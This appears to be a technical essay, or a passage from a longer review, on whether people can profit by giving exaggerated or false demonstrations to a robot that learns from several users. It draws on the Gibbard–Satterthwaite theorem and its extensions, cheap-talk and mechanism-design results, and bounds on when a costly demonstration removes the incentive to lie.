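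We can avoid this by working with the probabilities of individual moves instead of treating each sequence separately. Each combination of time step, location and move gets one unknown, which is the probability that the person is at that location at that step and makes that move. With 40 steps, 30 locations and four moves, there are only 4,800 unknowns. The constraints on them are all linear: no probability can be negative, the person must begin at the starting point, and the probability of being at a location at one step must equal the probability of having moved there from the step before. The feature counts are also linear in these probabilities, because each is the sum of the probabilities multiplied by the features at each location.

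The last step is to choose the probabilities that minimize the squared distance between the resulting feature counts and the target. This is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which standard methods solve in polynomial time, so the work grows only as some fixed power of the problem's size. The solver took very little time in the December tests. Ziebart and colleagues had used a similar shortcut for learning, calculating how often a person would visit each state instead of listing every route.

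The December paper concludes that a person's best response can be computed in polynomial time, but the derivation supports a slightly weaker claim. It finds behaviour whose feature counts are as close as possible to the target, and when the target is out of reach, the closest counts do not necessarily lead to the most reward. The July paper is more careful. It says that optimising the robot's inference directly is hard, treats the feature counts as an effective stand-in, and calls the resulting demonstration an approximate best response. A smaller gap is that the probabilities may describe a mixture of several routes, while a person giving one demonstration has to take one route.

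Neither gap offers much protection, since a manipulator only needs a lie that works better than honesty. Lack of information is a bigger obstacle. To calculate her target, Ines needs to know which features the robot tracks, how it learns, how many people it is learning from and the total of the other people's counts. She does not need each person's counts, because the formula uses only the total. A company could keep that total and the details of its algorithm secret. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise describes data labelers as strategic once they understand how the system combines their answers.

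A rough idea of what other people want is often enough to know which way to exaggerate. Ines can see without a solver that if her colleagues prefer staples, she should make more paperclips. But she cannot easily judge how far to go. Overshooting could leave her with a result she likes less than the one she would get by being honest, particularly when she wants something between the extremes.

### The test on a grid

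Fickinger and colleagues tried the attack in a simulation with two people and a robot on a five-by-six grid with three features. Each person gave one demonstration, which began in the bottom left corner and lasted 40 steps. The robot pooled the two demonstrations, fitted a single reward function to them with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and planned the best route for that function.

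The strategic person had weights of 0.9, 1 and 0, so they cared almost equally about the first two features and not at all about the third. The solver searched for this person's best demonstration against two different partners, taking into account both the reward from the demonstration and its effect on the robot.

| Partner's weights | What the partner cares about | Strategic person's best demonstration |
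|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | Only the first feature | The honest one |
| 0, 0, 1 | Only the third feature | A different one |

The difference probably depends on how much the partner's preferences overlap with the strategic person's. A partner who cares about the first feature pulls the robot toward something the strategic person also values highly, so there is less to correct, and exaggerating may not be worth the reward given up during the demonstration. The strategic person has more reason to exaggerate when the partner cares only about the third feature, which is worthless to the strategic person.

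This fits a finding by Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, cited by Fickinger and colleagues, that feature matching recovers a good policy when the demonstrators' reward functions are random variations on a shared one. Pooling works well for people who broadly agree, and they have less reason to manipulate it. People are most tempted to exaggerate when the group would otherwise override their preferences.

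A simulation with two people is enough to show that the method is not strategyproof, because a single profitable lie proves it. The lie appeared on a small grid with a standard learning method and an ordinary partner, so profitable lies do not require an unusual setup. The case in which honesty did best is weaker evidence, because an approximate solver may have missed a better lie.

The test gives little evidence of how often manipulation would benefit the person doing it. Two partners are too few to estimate a frequency, and the partner was always honest. The grid also leaves out most of what would matter in a larger group, where each demonstration has less effect on the average and several people may exaggerate at once. The test involved no real people. A program calculated the strategic demonstration with the partner's demonstration already in hand. A person would have had to guess what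 the partner would do, then carry out a 40-step plan that made sense only as a signal. Fickinger and colleagues describe the problems they solved as fairly simple and call for more general theory and more complicated real-world cases.

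## Why no reasonable rule removes the incentive

Maximum entropy IRL rewards exaggeration, but designers could instead have the robot take medians rather than averages, estimate each person's rewards separately, or ignore extreme demonstrations. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that such changes can achieve little when people may hold any preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved this result about voting in 1973 and 1975.

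### What the theorem says

The theorem covers rules that take each voter's ranking of the options and pick one option without using chance. Gibbard (1977) states in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that every such rule is manipulable (not strategyproof), dictatorial, or limited to at most two possible outcomes. A rule is dictatorial if one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes.

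Rules with two outcomes can be strategyproof. In a majority vote between paperclips and staples, voting for the item you like less can only help it win. A dictatorship is also strategyproof, because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's ranking affects the outcome.

Majority voting can reward misreporting when there is a third option. Conitzer and Walsh give an example in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that we can adapt to the office robot. Ines votes for paperclips, her colleague Mara votes for pins, and ties go to whichever item comes first in the alphabet. Karl likes staples best, then pins, then paperclips. If he votes for staples, there is a three-way tie and the robot makes paperclips, his least favourite, so he does better by voting for pins, which then win by two votes to one.

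### Why it holds

The case of two voters and three items shows why no reasonable rule removes the incentive to lie. Suppose Ines and Karl each rank paperclips, pins and staples. Assume that each item wins for some pair of rankings and that neither voter can gain by lying. Once Ines has submitted her ranking, Karl has a menu of items he could get, depending on the ranking he submits. Since he cannot gain by lying, an honest ranking must get him his favourite item on the menu.

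Ines's favourite is always on that menu. Suppose it is paperclips. Some pair of rankings makes paperclips win. If Karl submits his ranking from that pair, Ines can get paperclips by submitting the other one, so her honest ranking must get them too.

Nothing else in her ranking affects the menu. Suppose two rankings with paperclips on top left different menus, the first with pins and the second without. A Karl who likes pins best and paperclips second would choose pins from the first menu and paperclips from the second. Ines would then gain by submitting the ranking that leaves pins off the menu, whatever her true ranking was.

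The menu also cannot contain exactly two items. Suppose that when Ines puts paperclips first, Karl can choose only paperclips or staples. Ines's true order is paperclips, pins, staples, and Karl's is pins, staples, paperclips. He takes staples, which she likes least. If she had put pins first, pins would have been on the menu and Karl would have taken them, so lying would have helped her.

Each ranking by Ines must therefore leave Karl either her favourite alone or all three items, and which of these it leaves can't depend on what her favourite is. If putting paperclips first left only paperclips while putting pins first left everything, an Ines who preferred pins, then paperclips, then staples would have a reason to lie and put paperclips first whenever Karl wanted staples. So either Ines always leaves only her favourite, which makes her a dictator, or she always leaves everything, which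 makes Karl one. The last two steps both need a third item, so the result doesn't apply to rules with two outcomes. Induction extends it to any number of voters.

### Actions instead of rankings

The theorem applies to demonstrations as well as rankings. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived it from a more general result about game forms. A game form specifies what each player can do and which outcome follows from each combination of actions, but not how much anyone values the outcomes. The actions could be rankings, scores or demonstrations, such as ten minutes of driving. Gibbard calls a game form straightforward if every player, whatever their preferences, has an action that is best regardless of what the others do. He proved that any straightforward game form with three or more outcomes must have a dictator.

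A game form does not label any action as honest. This makes it a good fit for demonstrations, because even a well-meaning person may depart from what an expert would do, as Ines did when she made one paperclip and one staple to teach the robot. A designer could still work out which preferences each demonstration indicates if everyone had a best demonstration that did not depend on other people. When the best demonstration does depend on what others do, two people with the same preferences may act differently because they expect their colleagues to do different things.

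### Adding chance

A robot could also use a lottery. Whether a lie helps someone then depends on how they compare lotteries, which their ranking doesn't show. Conitzer and Walsh give the example of someone who must choose between their second choice for certain and a coin toss between their first and last. If the three options are worth 3, 2 and 0 to them, the certain option is better, by 2 to 1.5. If they are worth 3, 1 and 0, the coin toss is better, by 1.5 to 1. In his 1977 paper, Gibbard therefore calls a scheme strategyproof only if no false ranking raises a voter's expected value under any numbers that fit their true ranking.

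Some schemes meet this standard. One is to draw a single ballot from a hat and adopt its first choice. Another is to draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them. Tossing a coin to decide between these two schemes also works. Gibbard calls all of these unattractive, then proves that every strategyproof scheme is of the same kind, a lottery over rules that are either unilateral, meaning only one person can affect the outcome, or duple, meaning only two fixed options can ever win.

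If there are at least three options, and we also require that an option never wins when everyone ranks some other option above it, the only rules left pick one person by lottery and choose that person's favorite option. The version that gives everyone an equal chance is called random dictatorship, and it is equivalent to drawing a ballot from a hat. A robot would do the same by picking one person at random and learning only from that person, which restores the shared payoff of the one-person assistance game.

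Random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their preferences, can miss good compromises. Suppose paperclips, pins and staples are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 to Ines, and 0, 0.9 and 1 to Karl. Random dictatorship gives each of them an even chance of 1 or 0, an expected value of 0.5. Pins would give them both 0.9. Gibbard proves that with three or more options, a strategyproof scheme that never misses an improvement of this kind must be a plain dictatorship.

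Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the result from rankings to any game form with finitely many players, actions and outcomes. Letting people express how strongly they feel therefore does not remove the incentive to misreport.

### From ballots to demonstrations

In the December 2020 model, a demonstration serves as a ballot and the robot's trajectory is the outcome. The game form is the algorithm that turns the demonstrations into a trajectory, or into a probability for each possible trajectory. Because the number of trajectories is finite, Fickinger and colleagues apply Gibbard's 1978 theorem and conclude that every straightforward algorithm is a lottery over unilateral and duple ones.

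The conclusion extends beyond existing algorithms. If a robot corrects for expected exaggeration in people's reports, that correction is part of the game form, so the theorem still applies.

The 1978 theorem, as stated, does not cover cases with infinitely many strategies. The July paper applies it to a model in which people can choose any probabilistic mixture of ways of behaving, which gives them infinitely many strategies. The December paper avoids this problem because its set of demonstrations is finite. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Infinite Sets of Outcomes* (Codognato, 2007) shows that with infinitely many outcomes, no game form is straightforward. Even a dictator may then have no best choice, for instance if they always want the robot to make one more paperclip.

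The theorem in the July paper also depends on how much the demonstrations themselves matter. Gibbard's players care only about the common outcome, but people in the July model also keep the reward they earn while demonstrating. Fickinger and colleagues give that reward a weight of α and the reward from the robot's later behaviour a weight of 1 − α. If α is 1, people demonstrate what they enjoy most, whatever the others do. Every algorithm is then straightforward, and the theorem's conclusion is false. For rules without chance, they therefore state the result only for sufficiently small α. If a person gains from a lie when α is zero, they still gain when α is slightly above zero, because the weighted reward they give up while demonstrating shrinks with α.

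How small α must be depends on the case. Suppose Ines again values paperclips, pins and staples at 1, 0.9 and 0. Two colleagues demonstrate pins and two demonstrate staples, and the robot makes whichever item most people demonstrated, tossing a coin to break ties. Ines earns α + 0.45(1 − α) if she demonstrates paperclips and 0.9 if she demonstrates pins, so demonstrating pins is better whenever α is below 9/11, or about 0.82. If she valued pins at only 0.2, α would have to be below 1/9. The December theorem needs no such condition because it leaves the reward from demonstrating out of people's objectives.

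### Can people prefer anything?

The theorem also requires that people can have any preferences over the outcomes. The proof relied on this several times, for example when it considered a case where Karl likes pins best and paperclips second. In both 2020 papers, however, a person's reward for a trajectory is the sum of their rewards for its steps, which rules out some preferences.

Suppose the robot makes two items in a row, each a paperclip or a staple. If a paperclip is always worth p to Ines and a staple is always worth s, then two paperclips are worth 2p, one of each is worth p + s, and two staples are worth 2s. Since p + s is halfway between 2p and 2s, she cannot prefer one of each to both alternatives.

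In this small world, a good rule is to let Ines and Karl choose one item each. Each does best by choosing the item they prefer, whatever the other does. Neither is a dictator, and the robot may make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The December model allows worlds like this one, so its theorem needs a further condition. The rule works for the same reason that imitating the average demonstration was safe when rewards were linear.

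The transfer is valid when the robot makes a single choice. The July paper points out that learning from several people is then voting, with some immediate reward for casting a vote. A reward function can assign any number to each option, so people can rank the options in any order. So no reasonable algorithm is straightforward in every environment, because it would have to be straightforward for single choices too.

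For longer tasks, the theorem applies if every trajectory the robot might produce contains a step that appears in none of the others. People's rewards for those steps can then rank the trajectories in any order. A robot that drives to one of several depots and stays there would meet this condition. The two-item robot would also meet it if its state recorded what it had already made, because adding a staple to a paperclip would then be a different step from adding a staple to a staple. Ines could then prefer one of each to any other combination. Her best choice of item would depend on Karl's, so the rule of one item each would no longer be straightforward.

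So the restriction may come from the model rather than the people. People often want one of each, and Ines will act on that wish even if the model has too few states to represent it.

Fickinger and colleagues argue against restricting preferences because rewards for real tasks can have many separate peaks. That is a good reason not to assume that everyone's preferences fall along a line, as they did with the thermostat, but it doesn't show that sums of rewards can produce every ordering. On their test grid, three weights determine a person's preferences over all the trajectories. The simulation showed that maximum entropy IRL isn't straightforward on that grid, but Gibbard's theorem doesn't establish whether some other reasonable algorithm would be. Restricting preferences doesn't guarantee an escape from the theorem's conclusion either, since economists have found fairly narrow families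 of preferences that still lead to dictatorship.

The December paper also says that the impossibility result survives if rewards are whole numbers up to some fixed limit. This cannot be right for every limit. If the limit is 1, each person either likes an option or doesn't. People can then name every option they like, and the rule can choose the one named most often. An honest list helps the options a person likes as much as possible and doesn't help the others, so lying cannot improve on it. For rules that choose one of K options without using chance, a limit of K − 1 is enough to restore the theorem, because people can then rank all the options without ties.

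Gibbard's 1977 theorem assumes that voters are never indifferent between options, and he shows that it fails if they can be. His counterexample has a dictator and a "prime henchman" who chooses among the options that the dictator likes equally. This scheme is strategyproof, but it is neither unilateral nor duple, nor a lottery over such rules. Gibbard replies that whenever nobody is indifferent, a strategyproof scheme must still behave like one of the lotteries he considers "grossly defective". This reply is convincing for elections but less so for robots, because sums of rewards often produce ties. For example, a paperclip followed by a staple is worth exactly as much as a staple followed by a paperclip.

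### How often a lie pays

Where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a profitable lie exists somewhere, and a designer might ignore such lies if they were rare enough. *Elections can be manipulated often* (Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan, 2008) gave the first general result against such rarity, for rules that choose among three options and treat them all alike. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) covered rules that favour some options over others.

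The result assumes that every voter's ranking is drawn at random, with all rankings equally likely. One voter then swaps their true ranking for another random one. The voters' chances of gaining from such a swap add up to at least C × ε^6, where C is a positive constant and ε is the share of cases in which one would have to change the winner to turn the rule into a dictatorship or a two-outcome rule. This bound does not shrink as the number of voters grows, though the total may be spread over more of them. The proof gives an extremely small C, but for rules that treat the options alike, the bound improves to a more reasonable constant times ε².

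Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the result to four or more options, again for rules that treat them alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that condition. They point out that a search engine in child-safe mode cannot treat all pages alike, and the same goes for a robot that must avoid dangerous actions. With n voters and k options, they prove that the share of cases in which someone can gain by lying is at least

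ε^15 / (10^39 × n^67 × k^166).

For ten voters, three options and an ε of 0.1, the bound is about 10^-200. Mossel and Rácz say that they did not try to make it tight. They prove that manipulable cases cannot become exponentially rare as voters and options are added, but their formula cannot be used to estimate whether a voter would gain by lying in 1% of cases or 30%.

All these results assume that every ranking is equally likely, but in practice some rankings are more common than others. Friedgut and colleagues note that no such result could hold for every distribution of preferences, because people's preferences might always fall in the cases where nobody gains by lying. A robot that serves people who mostly agree may be close to that situation.

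### Large groups, limited knowledge and coalitions

In a vote, one person's chance of changing the result falls as the group grows. Friedgut and colleagues note that when the option with the most first-place votes wins, the share of cases that any single voter can manipulate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. A vote matters only when the leading options are nearly tied, and if a million people vote at random, that happens on the order of once in a thousand elections. If the system instead averages the requests of a thousand people who share Ines's thermostat, asking for four degrees more always raises the temperature, but only by 0.004 degrees. Many people would find lying not worth the trouble under either rule, although neither is strategyproof.

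Researchers often assume that the manipulator knows how everyone else will vote, which Conitzer and Walsh call a rough approximation at best. McLennan's *Manipulation in Elections with Uncertain Preferences* (2007) considers a weaker requirement for elections with many voters. A voter who has only a probabilistic model of the others' preferences must not be able to raise their expected value by lying. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule out meeting this requirement, because it concerns the stronger requirement that an honest report be best whatever the others do.

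Limited knowledge does not make people honest, though. Many American voters avoid third-party candidates because they have heard that those candidates cannot win, and they need no detailed poll to do so. Conitzer and Walsh note that a candidate whom most voters like may lose because nobody realises how popular the candidate is, and nobody can learn this from the votes afterwards. People who know less about the contest also cast less effective votes. A robot that learns from strategic demonstrations could likewise overlook an option that most of its users would have liked.

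Coalitions have much more influence than individuals. Conitzer and Walsh report that, for a very large class of voting rules and under some assumptions about how preferences are distributed, manipulators' chance of being able to change the outcome goes to zero if their number grows more slowly than the square root of the number of voters. If it grows faster, the chance goes to one. The square root of a million is a thousand, so a system with a million users could be exposed to an organised group of a few thousand. Such a group may not need much coordination, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem extends to a model in which one member announces a strategic vote and the others either copy it or vote sincerely.

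One person with many accounts can act as a coalition. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes each voter casts a single ballot. According to Conitzer and Walsh, the set of rules under which nobody gains by voting more than once is even less appealing than Gibbard's.

### Standard ways around the theorem

Since the 1970s, many researchers have looked for ways to escape the theorem. One hope, dating from 1989, was that profitable lies would be too hard to compute. Single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidate in each round, does make them hard to find in the worst case. In practice, Walsh often found manipulations of it quickly, even with hundreds of candidates. With only three options, a voter can try all six rankings. The December paper's polynomial-time attack raises the same doubt about feature matching.

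The two best-known ways to remove the incentive to misreport are to use payments and to restrict preferences. Payments can charge people for the losses their influence imposes on others, but Fickinger and colleagues set them aside because no money changes hands in their model. Restricting preferences works when people's true preferences satisfy the restriction, as with temperatures on a dial. A designer cannot make preferences satisfy it by rejecting reports that don't. As Conitzer and Walsh point out, anyone whose true preferences violate the restriction would then have to misreport them to be counted.

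## Whether the system can see through false signals

A capable system might correct for people's exaggeration. If Ines always asked for two degrees more than she wanted, the thermostat could subtract two. This would work if she exaggerated only out of habit, but she does it for a reason, so she can adapt to the correction.

### Correcting for exaggeration

*Communication for Public Goods* (Kawamura, 2008) models a decision maker who wants to maximize social welfare. Each person sends a message, and the decision maker interprets the messages knowing why people send them. Each person's discomfort is the square of the distance between the outcome and their ideal, as with the thermostat, so the model fits Ines and Karl's office with little change. Suppose Ines and Karl each privately know their ideal temperature, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 14 to 26 degrees. The system sets the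 room to the average of its estimates of the two ideals.

Better decoding of exaggerated requests changes what Ines has to ask for, but not the ideal she wants the system to infer. She wants 22 degrees and expects Karl's ideal to be 20 on average, so she needs the system to infer that hers is 24. If it takes requests literally, she asks for 24. If it has learned that people double their distance from 20, it reads 24 as 22, so she asks for 28, which it reads as 24.

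Kawamura proves that with two or more people, no equilibrium reveals everyone's exact ideal, though some information still gets through. In the most informative equilibrium for two people, everyone who wants less than about 19 degrees sends the same message, and everyone who wants more than about 21 sends another. The system can infer that Ines wants more than about 21 degrees, but not whether she wants 22 or 26. People with ideals closer to 20 have less reason to exaggerate, so their messages are more precise. With six people, the two extreme messages cover everyone outside the range from 19.7 to 20.3.

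The system could ask only whether each person wants the room warmer or cooler than 20. Nobody can exaggerate the answer, and Kawamura shows that answering honestly is an equilibrium for a group of any size. As the group grows, even the most informative equilibrium comes closer to conveying only this two-way answer, so the system learns the direction of each preference but almost nothing about its strength. Offering more answers does not help much. On a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", Kawamura's formula implies that about 97% of people in a group of ten would choose one of the two extremes.

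The table applies the model to the office, averaging over all the ideals that Ines and Karl might have.

| What the system learns | Average discomfort per person |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so it sets 20 degrees | 12 |
| Whether each person wants it warmer or cooler than 20 | 7.5 |
| What the most informative equilibrium reveals | 6.9 |
| Both ideals exactly | 6 |

Directions alone provide three quarters of the possible improvement, partly because ideals are spread evenly around 20 and the system knows it. Having only directions is a bigger problem when one person's strong preference should outweigh another's weak one, as when claims of 1 and 0 concealed that Ines valued paperclips at 0.9. Kawamura notes that a system that knows how preferences are distributed in a large group can predict the average without asking anyone. A system that doesn't know the distribution has to rely on reports, and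 full honesty is still not an equilibrium in Kawamura's version of that case.

### The revelation principle

The revelation principle lets economists draw conclusions about all more elaborate schemes, such as those with several rounds of questions or a detailed model of how people lie, without examining them one by one. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Gibbard formulated the first version in his 1973 paper, and several economists later extended it to people who do the best they can given what they expect of others.

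Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, explains the principle with a trusted mediator. Take any system that decodes strategic signals, and suppose everyone already sends it the signal that serves them best. A second system could instead ask Ines and Karl, each in confidence, for their true preferences. It would work out what signal each of them would have sent to the first system, then do whatever the first system would have done.

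Ines cannot gain by lying to the second system. A lie would make it use a signal meant for someone with other preferences. She could have sent that signal to the first system herself, but chose not to because it served her less well. The second system therefore gets honest answers and produces the same result as the first.

So even a decoder that understands everyone's strategy perfectly can achieve only what could also be achieved by a rule that asks people directly and makes honesty their best strategy. The argument assumes that people have found their best signals. A system might outwit people who misjudge how it works, but only until they learn. The principle also doesn't guarantee a good result, because the same rule may have other, worse equilibria, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out.

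### When honesty only has to pay on average

Gibbard's impossibility theorems do not cover rules under which honesty is each person's best strategy only on average, given what they expect of others. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a 1979 scheme that meets this weaker standard and uses payments to provide public goods efficiently while balancing its budget. Schemes that make honesty best whatever others do generally fail to achieve both. The 1979 scheme works only if participation is compulsory.

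The robots in the 2020 papers cannot charge anyone. *Efficient Compromising* (Börgers and Postl, 2009) studies a similar case without money, in which two people know that they rank three options in opposite orders. Suppose Ines ranks paperclips first, then pins, then staples, and Karl ranks them in reverse. Each values their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0, but only that person knows how much they value pins. Total value is highest if the robot makes pins whenever the two values for pins add up to more than 1. Börgers and Postl prove that no rule that always does this can make honesty the best strategy for both people, even on average.

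The obstacle is that probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. One way to keep Ines honest is for the robot, when it doesn't make pins, to make paperclips with a probability of 1 minus Karl's value for pins. She then prefers pins exactly when her value and Karl's add up to more than 1. The same goes for Karl and staples. If Ines values pins at 0.3 and Karl values them at 0.4, she needs a 60% chance of paperclips and he needs a 70% chance of staples, which add up to 130%. Other schemes can spread these chances differently across cases, but Börgers and Postl show that they all require the same averages, which are too high.

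The impossibility therefore still holds under the weaker standard, but the loss is very small. If all values for pins between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the best rule that keeps people honest loses about 0.015% of the total. It differs from the ideal only in not making pins when one person values them below about 0.08. Across 100 distributions of values, the loss stayed under 0.025%.

Rules that make honesty the best choice whatever the other person does can lose much more. In the same example, random dictatorship loses about 14%. Tossing a coin between the two favourites, unless both people say they would rather have pins, loses about 3.6%.

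The weaker standard works only if the designer knows how preferences are distributed and people share those expectations. It may also require keeping people's preferences secret from one another. In one of Myerson's examples, a mediator helps a buyer and a seller agree on a price. A seller who has no use for the object expects $33.33 whether he admits this or pretends to value it highly. If he first hears that the buyer is eager, he expects about $67 by pretending but only $50 by being honest.

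### Opponents who hide their goals

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) builds deception into the learning problem, which it models as a game between an attacker and a defender. Only the attacker knows its reward function, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The defender has to work out what the attacker wants while trying to stop it.

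In Zhang and colleagues' example, a thief can rob a museum or a gallery in each of two rounds, and a guard can protect one of them. A robbery at the guarded building succeeds half the time. Old records show that the thief valued the gallery at 2/3 and the museum at 1/3, but these values have since switched. A guard who trusts the records protects the gallery both times, so the thief robs the museum twice and earns 4/3 in total. A guard who ignores the records tosses a coin in the first round, sees the thief go to the museum, and protects it in the second. The thief's expected total is then 5/6.

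This calculation assumes that the thief goes straight to the museum. Suppose the thief instead robs the gallery first, expecting to earn 1/4. The guard concludes that the thief prefers the gallery and protects it in the second round, while the thief takes 2/3 from the museum. The total is 11/12, so bluffing earns the thief more than going straight to the museum. Learning during the game still helps the guard, but a guard who assumes the first move shows the thief's true preference can be fooled.

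The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues propose accounts for bluffing by attackers. They tested it on simulated computer networks, where attackers gained less against it than against a defender who relied on past attacks. The defender relying on past attacks had generally inferred the wrong goal, so the test mainly shows the danger of outdated evidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attackers cannot keep up a deception indefinitely, because they eventually have to pursue their real target.

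This limit on deception may not apply to Ines. A thief has to go to the museum to rob it, but Ines gets her paperclips from the robot and may never have to drop her pretence. Her interests also partly match the robot's, because she wants it to know that she likes paperclips and misleads it only about how much. The thief would prefer the guard to know nothing. A robot with several principals also has to weigh their hidden preferences against one another, while the guard only has to limit what one thief takes.

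*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that a learner that always behaves the same way may never discover what the other player wants, however long it watches. For instance, rangers who always patrol the same route see only how poachers respond to that route. Two poachers with different goals might respond identically to it but differently to a new one.

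Bergerault and colleagues propose that the learner vary its own behaviour in the ways that reveal the most about the other player's rewards. After an initial exploration phase, the loss from acting on what it has learned shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of further rounds, so four times as many rounds halve the loss. They prove that no method can achieve a substantially faster rate in the hardest cases. In a simulated anti-poaching task, their method roughly matched or beat the alternatives.

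This method resolves ambiguity but doesn't protect against deception. In the model, the other player responds almost optimally to each policy without considering how the learner will use the response. A thermostat could likewise try 19 degrees one day and 23 the next, and record who puts on a jumper. If Ines knew that her reactions would determine the temperature for the rest of the year, she might put on a jumper at 23 to get a warmer setting.

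### Evidence that is hard to fake

A system can avoid the problem if it has evidence that people had no reason to distort. Fickinger and colleagues say that one of the mistakes behind Tay was training it on users who knew they could manipulate it instead of on conversations recorded "in the wild". Suppose the building's records from before it installed the learning thermostat show that Ines kept her old office at 22 degrees. She could not have been trying to influence a system she didn't know about. If the records are enough to establish what she wants, the system doesn't have to ask her, and the revelation principle's limit doesn't apply because she has no private information left to report.

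Such records are rarely that conclusive. Ines's tastes may have changed, as the thief's did, or she may have saved money by keeping her office cooler than she liked. The records also don't show how her discomfort compares with Karl's. And the method works properly only once, because people who learn that a system uses their records have a reason to shape the next ones.

Records can still limit how much people exaggerate. Economists call this partial verification. Green and Laffont (1986) analysed it in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* by letting the claims a person can make depend on the truth. Suppose the office records would expose any request more than one degree from a person's ideal. Ines's ideal is 22, and she still wants the system to believe it is 24, but she can ask for at most 23. Everyone who wants a room warmer than 20 asks for one degree too many, so the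 system subtracts one from her request and correctly concludes that she wants 22. The correction works because Ines can't offset it by asking for a higher temperature without being exposed.

A rule that relied on honest requests could not achieve this, because Ines would ask for 23 instead of 22. The revelation principle therefore fails in this case. Green and Laffont identified the condition under which it holds. Roughly, if someone who wants 22 can pass for 23, and someone who wants 23 can pass for 24, then someone who wants 22 must also be able to pass for 24. The one-degree limit violates this condition because it prevents someone who wants 22 from passing for 24.

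Inference can therefore avoid the incentive problem when people could not have shaped the evidence, or could have shaped it only within limits that the system accounts for correctly. The second condition is hard to meet. If Ines can actually exaggerate by three degrees without being caught, she asks for 25, the system corrects this to 24, and she gets the room temperature she wants. The correction also hurts honest people. If Karl asks for the 18 degrees he wants, the system still corrects for exaggeration and treats his preference as 19.

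*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, a 2021 paper, proves that when the revelation principle fails, finding the best rule is NP-hard even with only two possible outcomes, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every case.

Checks can also miss lies. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) shows that some people may then lie even if the system checks every claim. Suppose honesty gives Ines a 10% chance of the outcome she wants, an undetected lie gives her a 60% chance, and a detected lie gives her none. If the check misses one lie in five, lying gives her a 12% chance. People who expect little from honesty have the least to lose, so the system has to limit how much they can gain from an extreme claim.

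A lie may also be possible but costly. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) credits Kephart and Conitzer with finding conditions on these costs under which a designer loses nothing by considering only rules that make people truthful. Fickinger and colleagues' proposal relies on the cost to a person of giving a false demonstration, and they describe it as a soft version of partial verification.

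## When a false demonstration costs the person who gives it

In both 2020 papers, Fickinger and colleagues propose that a robot learn from work people do for their own benefit. If Ines keeps the items she makes while the robot watches, and she makes staples just to influence it, she ends up with staples she would not otherwise have made. In the December paper, they call this a collegial mechanism. They define a game as collegial enough if people get a sufficient share of their rewards through their own actions.

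Fickinger and colleagues add the reward from the demonstration itself, which their December impossibility result left out, so each person chooses the demonstration that maximises

β × (reward from the demonstration) + (expected reward from the robot's later behaviour).

The direct-reward weight β measures how much a person cares about the immediate result relative to what the robot does afterwards. The July paper's α expresses the same thing on another scale, and β = α/(1 − α). The α of 9/11 in the earlier example corresponds to a β of 4.5.

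Suppose Ines values paperclips, pins and staples at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. She and two colleagues each make one item, and the robot then makes whichever kind most of them made, breaking ties at random. One colleague makes a pin and the other a staple. If Ines makes a paperclip, the three kinds tie and the robot's item is worth 1/3 to her on average. If she makes a pin, the robot makes a pin, worth 0.4 to her. By lying, she gains about 0.067 from the robot's item and loses 0.1β on her own, where β is the weight she gives her own item relative to the robot's. She therefore benefits only if β is below 2/3.

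### How large β has to be

A person cannot benefit from a false demonstration if they lose more by giving it than they could gain from the robot's behaviour. Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. A person who gives any demonstration other than the best one then loses at least 1 in reward, or β after weighting, and can gain at most M from the robot's behaviour. Fickinger and colleagues conclude that every mechanism is straightforward if β is greater than M.

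For other rewards, they define γ as the smallest gap between anyone's highest reward and that person's next-highest, and the condition becomes β > M/γ. For Ines's preferences, this requires a β above 0.5/0.1 = 5, although 2/3 was enough in the example. The bound is higher because it has to work for every rule the robot might use.

Both bounds hold for a single choice, provided nobody has two favourites. But the December paper defines M as a cap on the reward from one step, and its robot takes many steps. Suppose β is 3, everyone makes ten items, and the robot then makes ten of whichever kind people made most. Ines values paperclips at 2, pins at 1 and staples at 0, so M is 2. Two colleagues make only pins and two make only staples.

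| Ines makes | Robot makes | Her own items × β | Robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten paperclips | Ten pins or ten staples, by coin toss | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Nine paperclips and one pin | Ten pins | 57 | 10 | 67 |

In this example, β is greater than M, but the person still gains by lying. The bound holds only if M caps the reward from everything the robot does, which is 20 here.

The gap γ needs the same correction. Suppose a driver passes a viewpoint worth 10, then chooses between roads worth 2 and 1.9. The gap between the highest reward and the next is 8, but taking the worse road loses the driver only 0.1. Chance can also make the loss from a lie small, even when rewards are whole numbers, because a detour with a 1% chance of losing one unit loses only 0.01 on average. A correct bound would therefore use the smallest expected loss from any demonstration worse than the best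 one. Longer tasks tend to raise M and shrink this loss, so the β they require can be very large.

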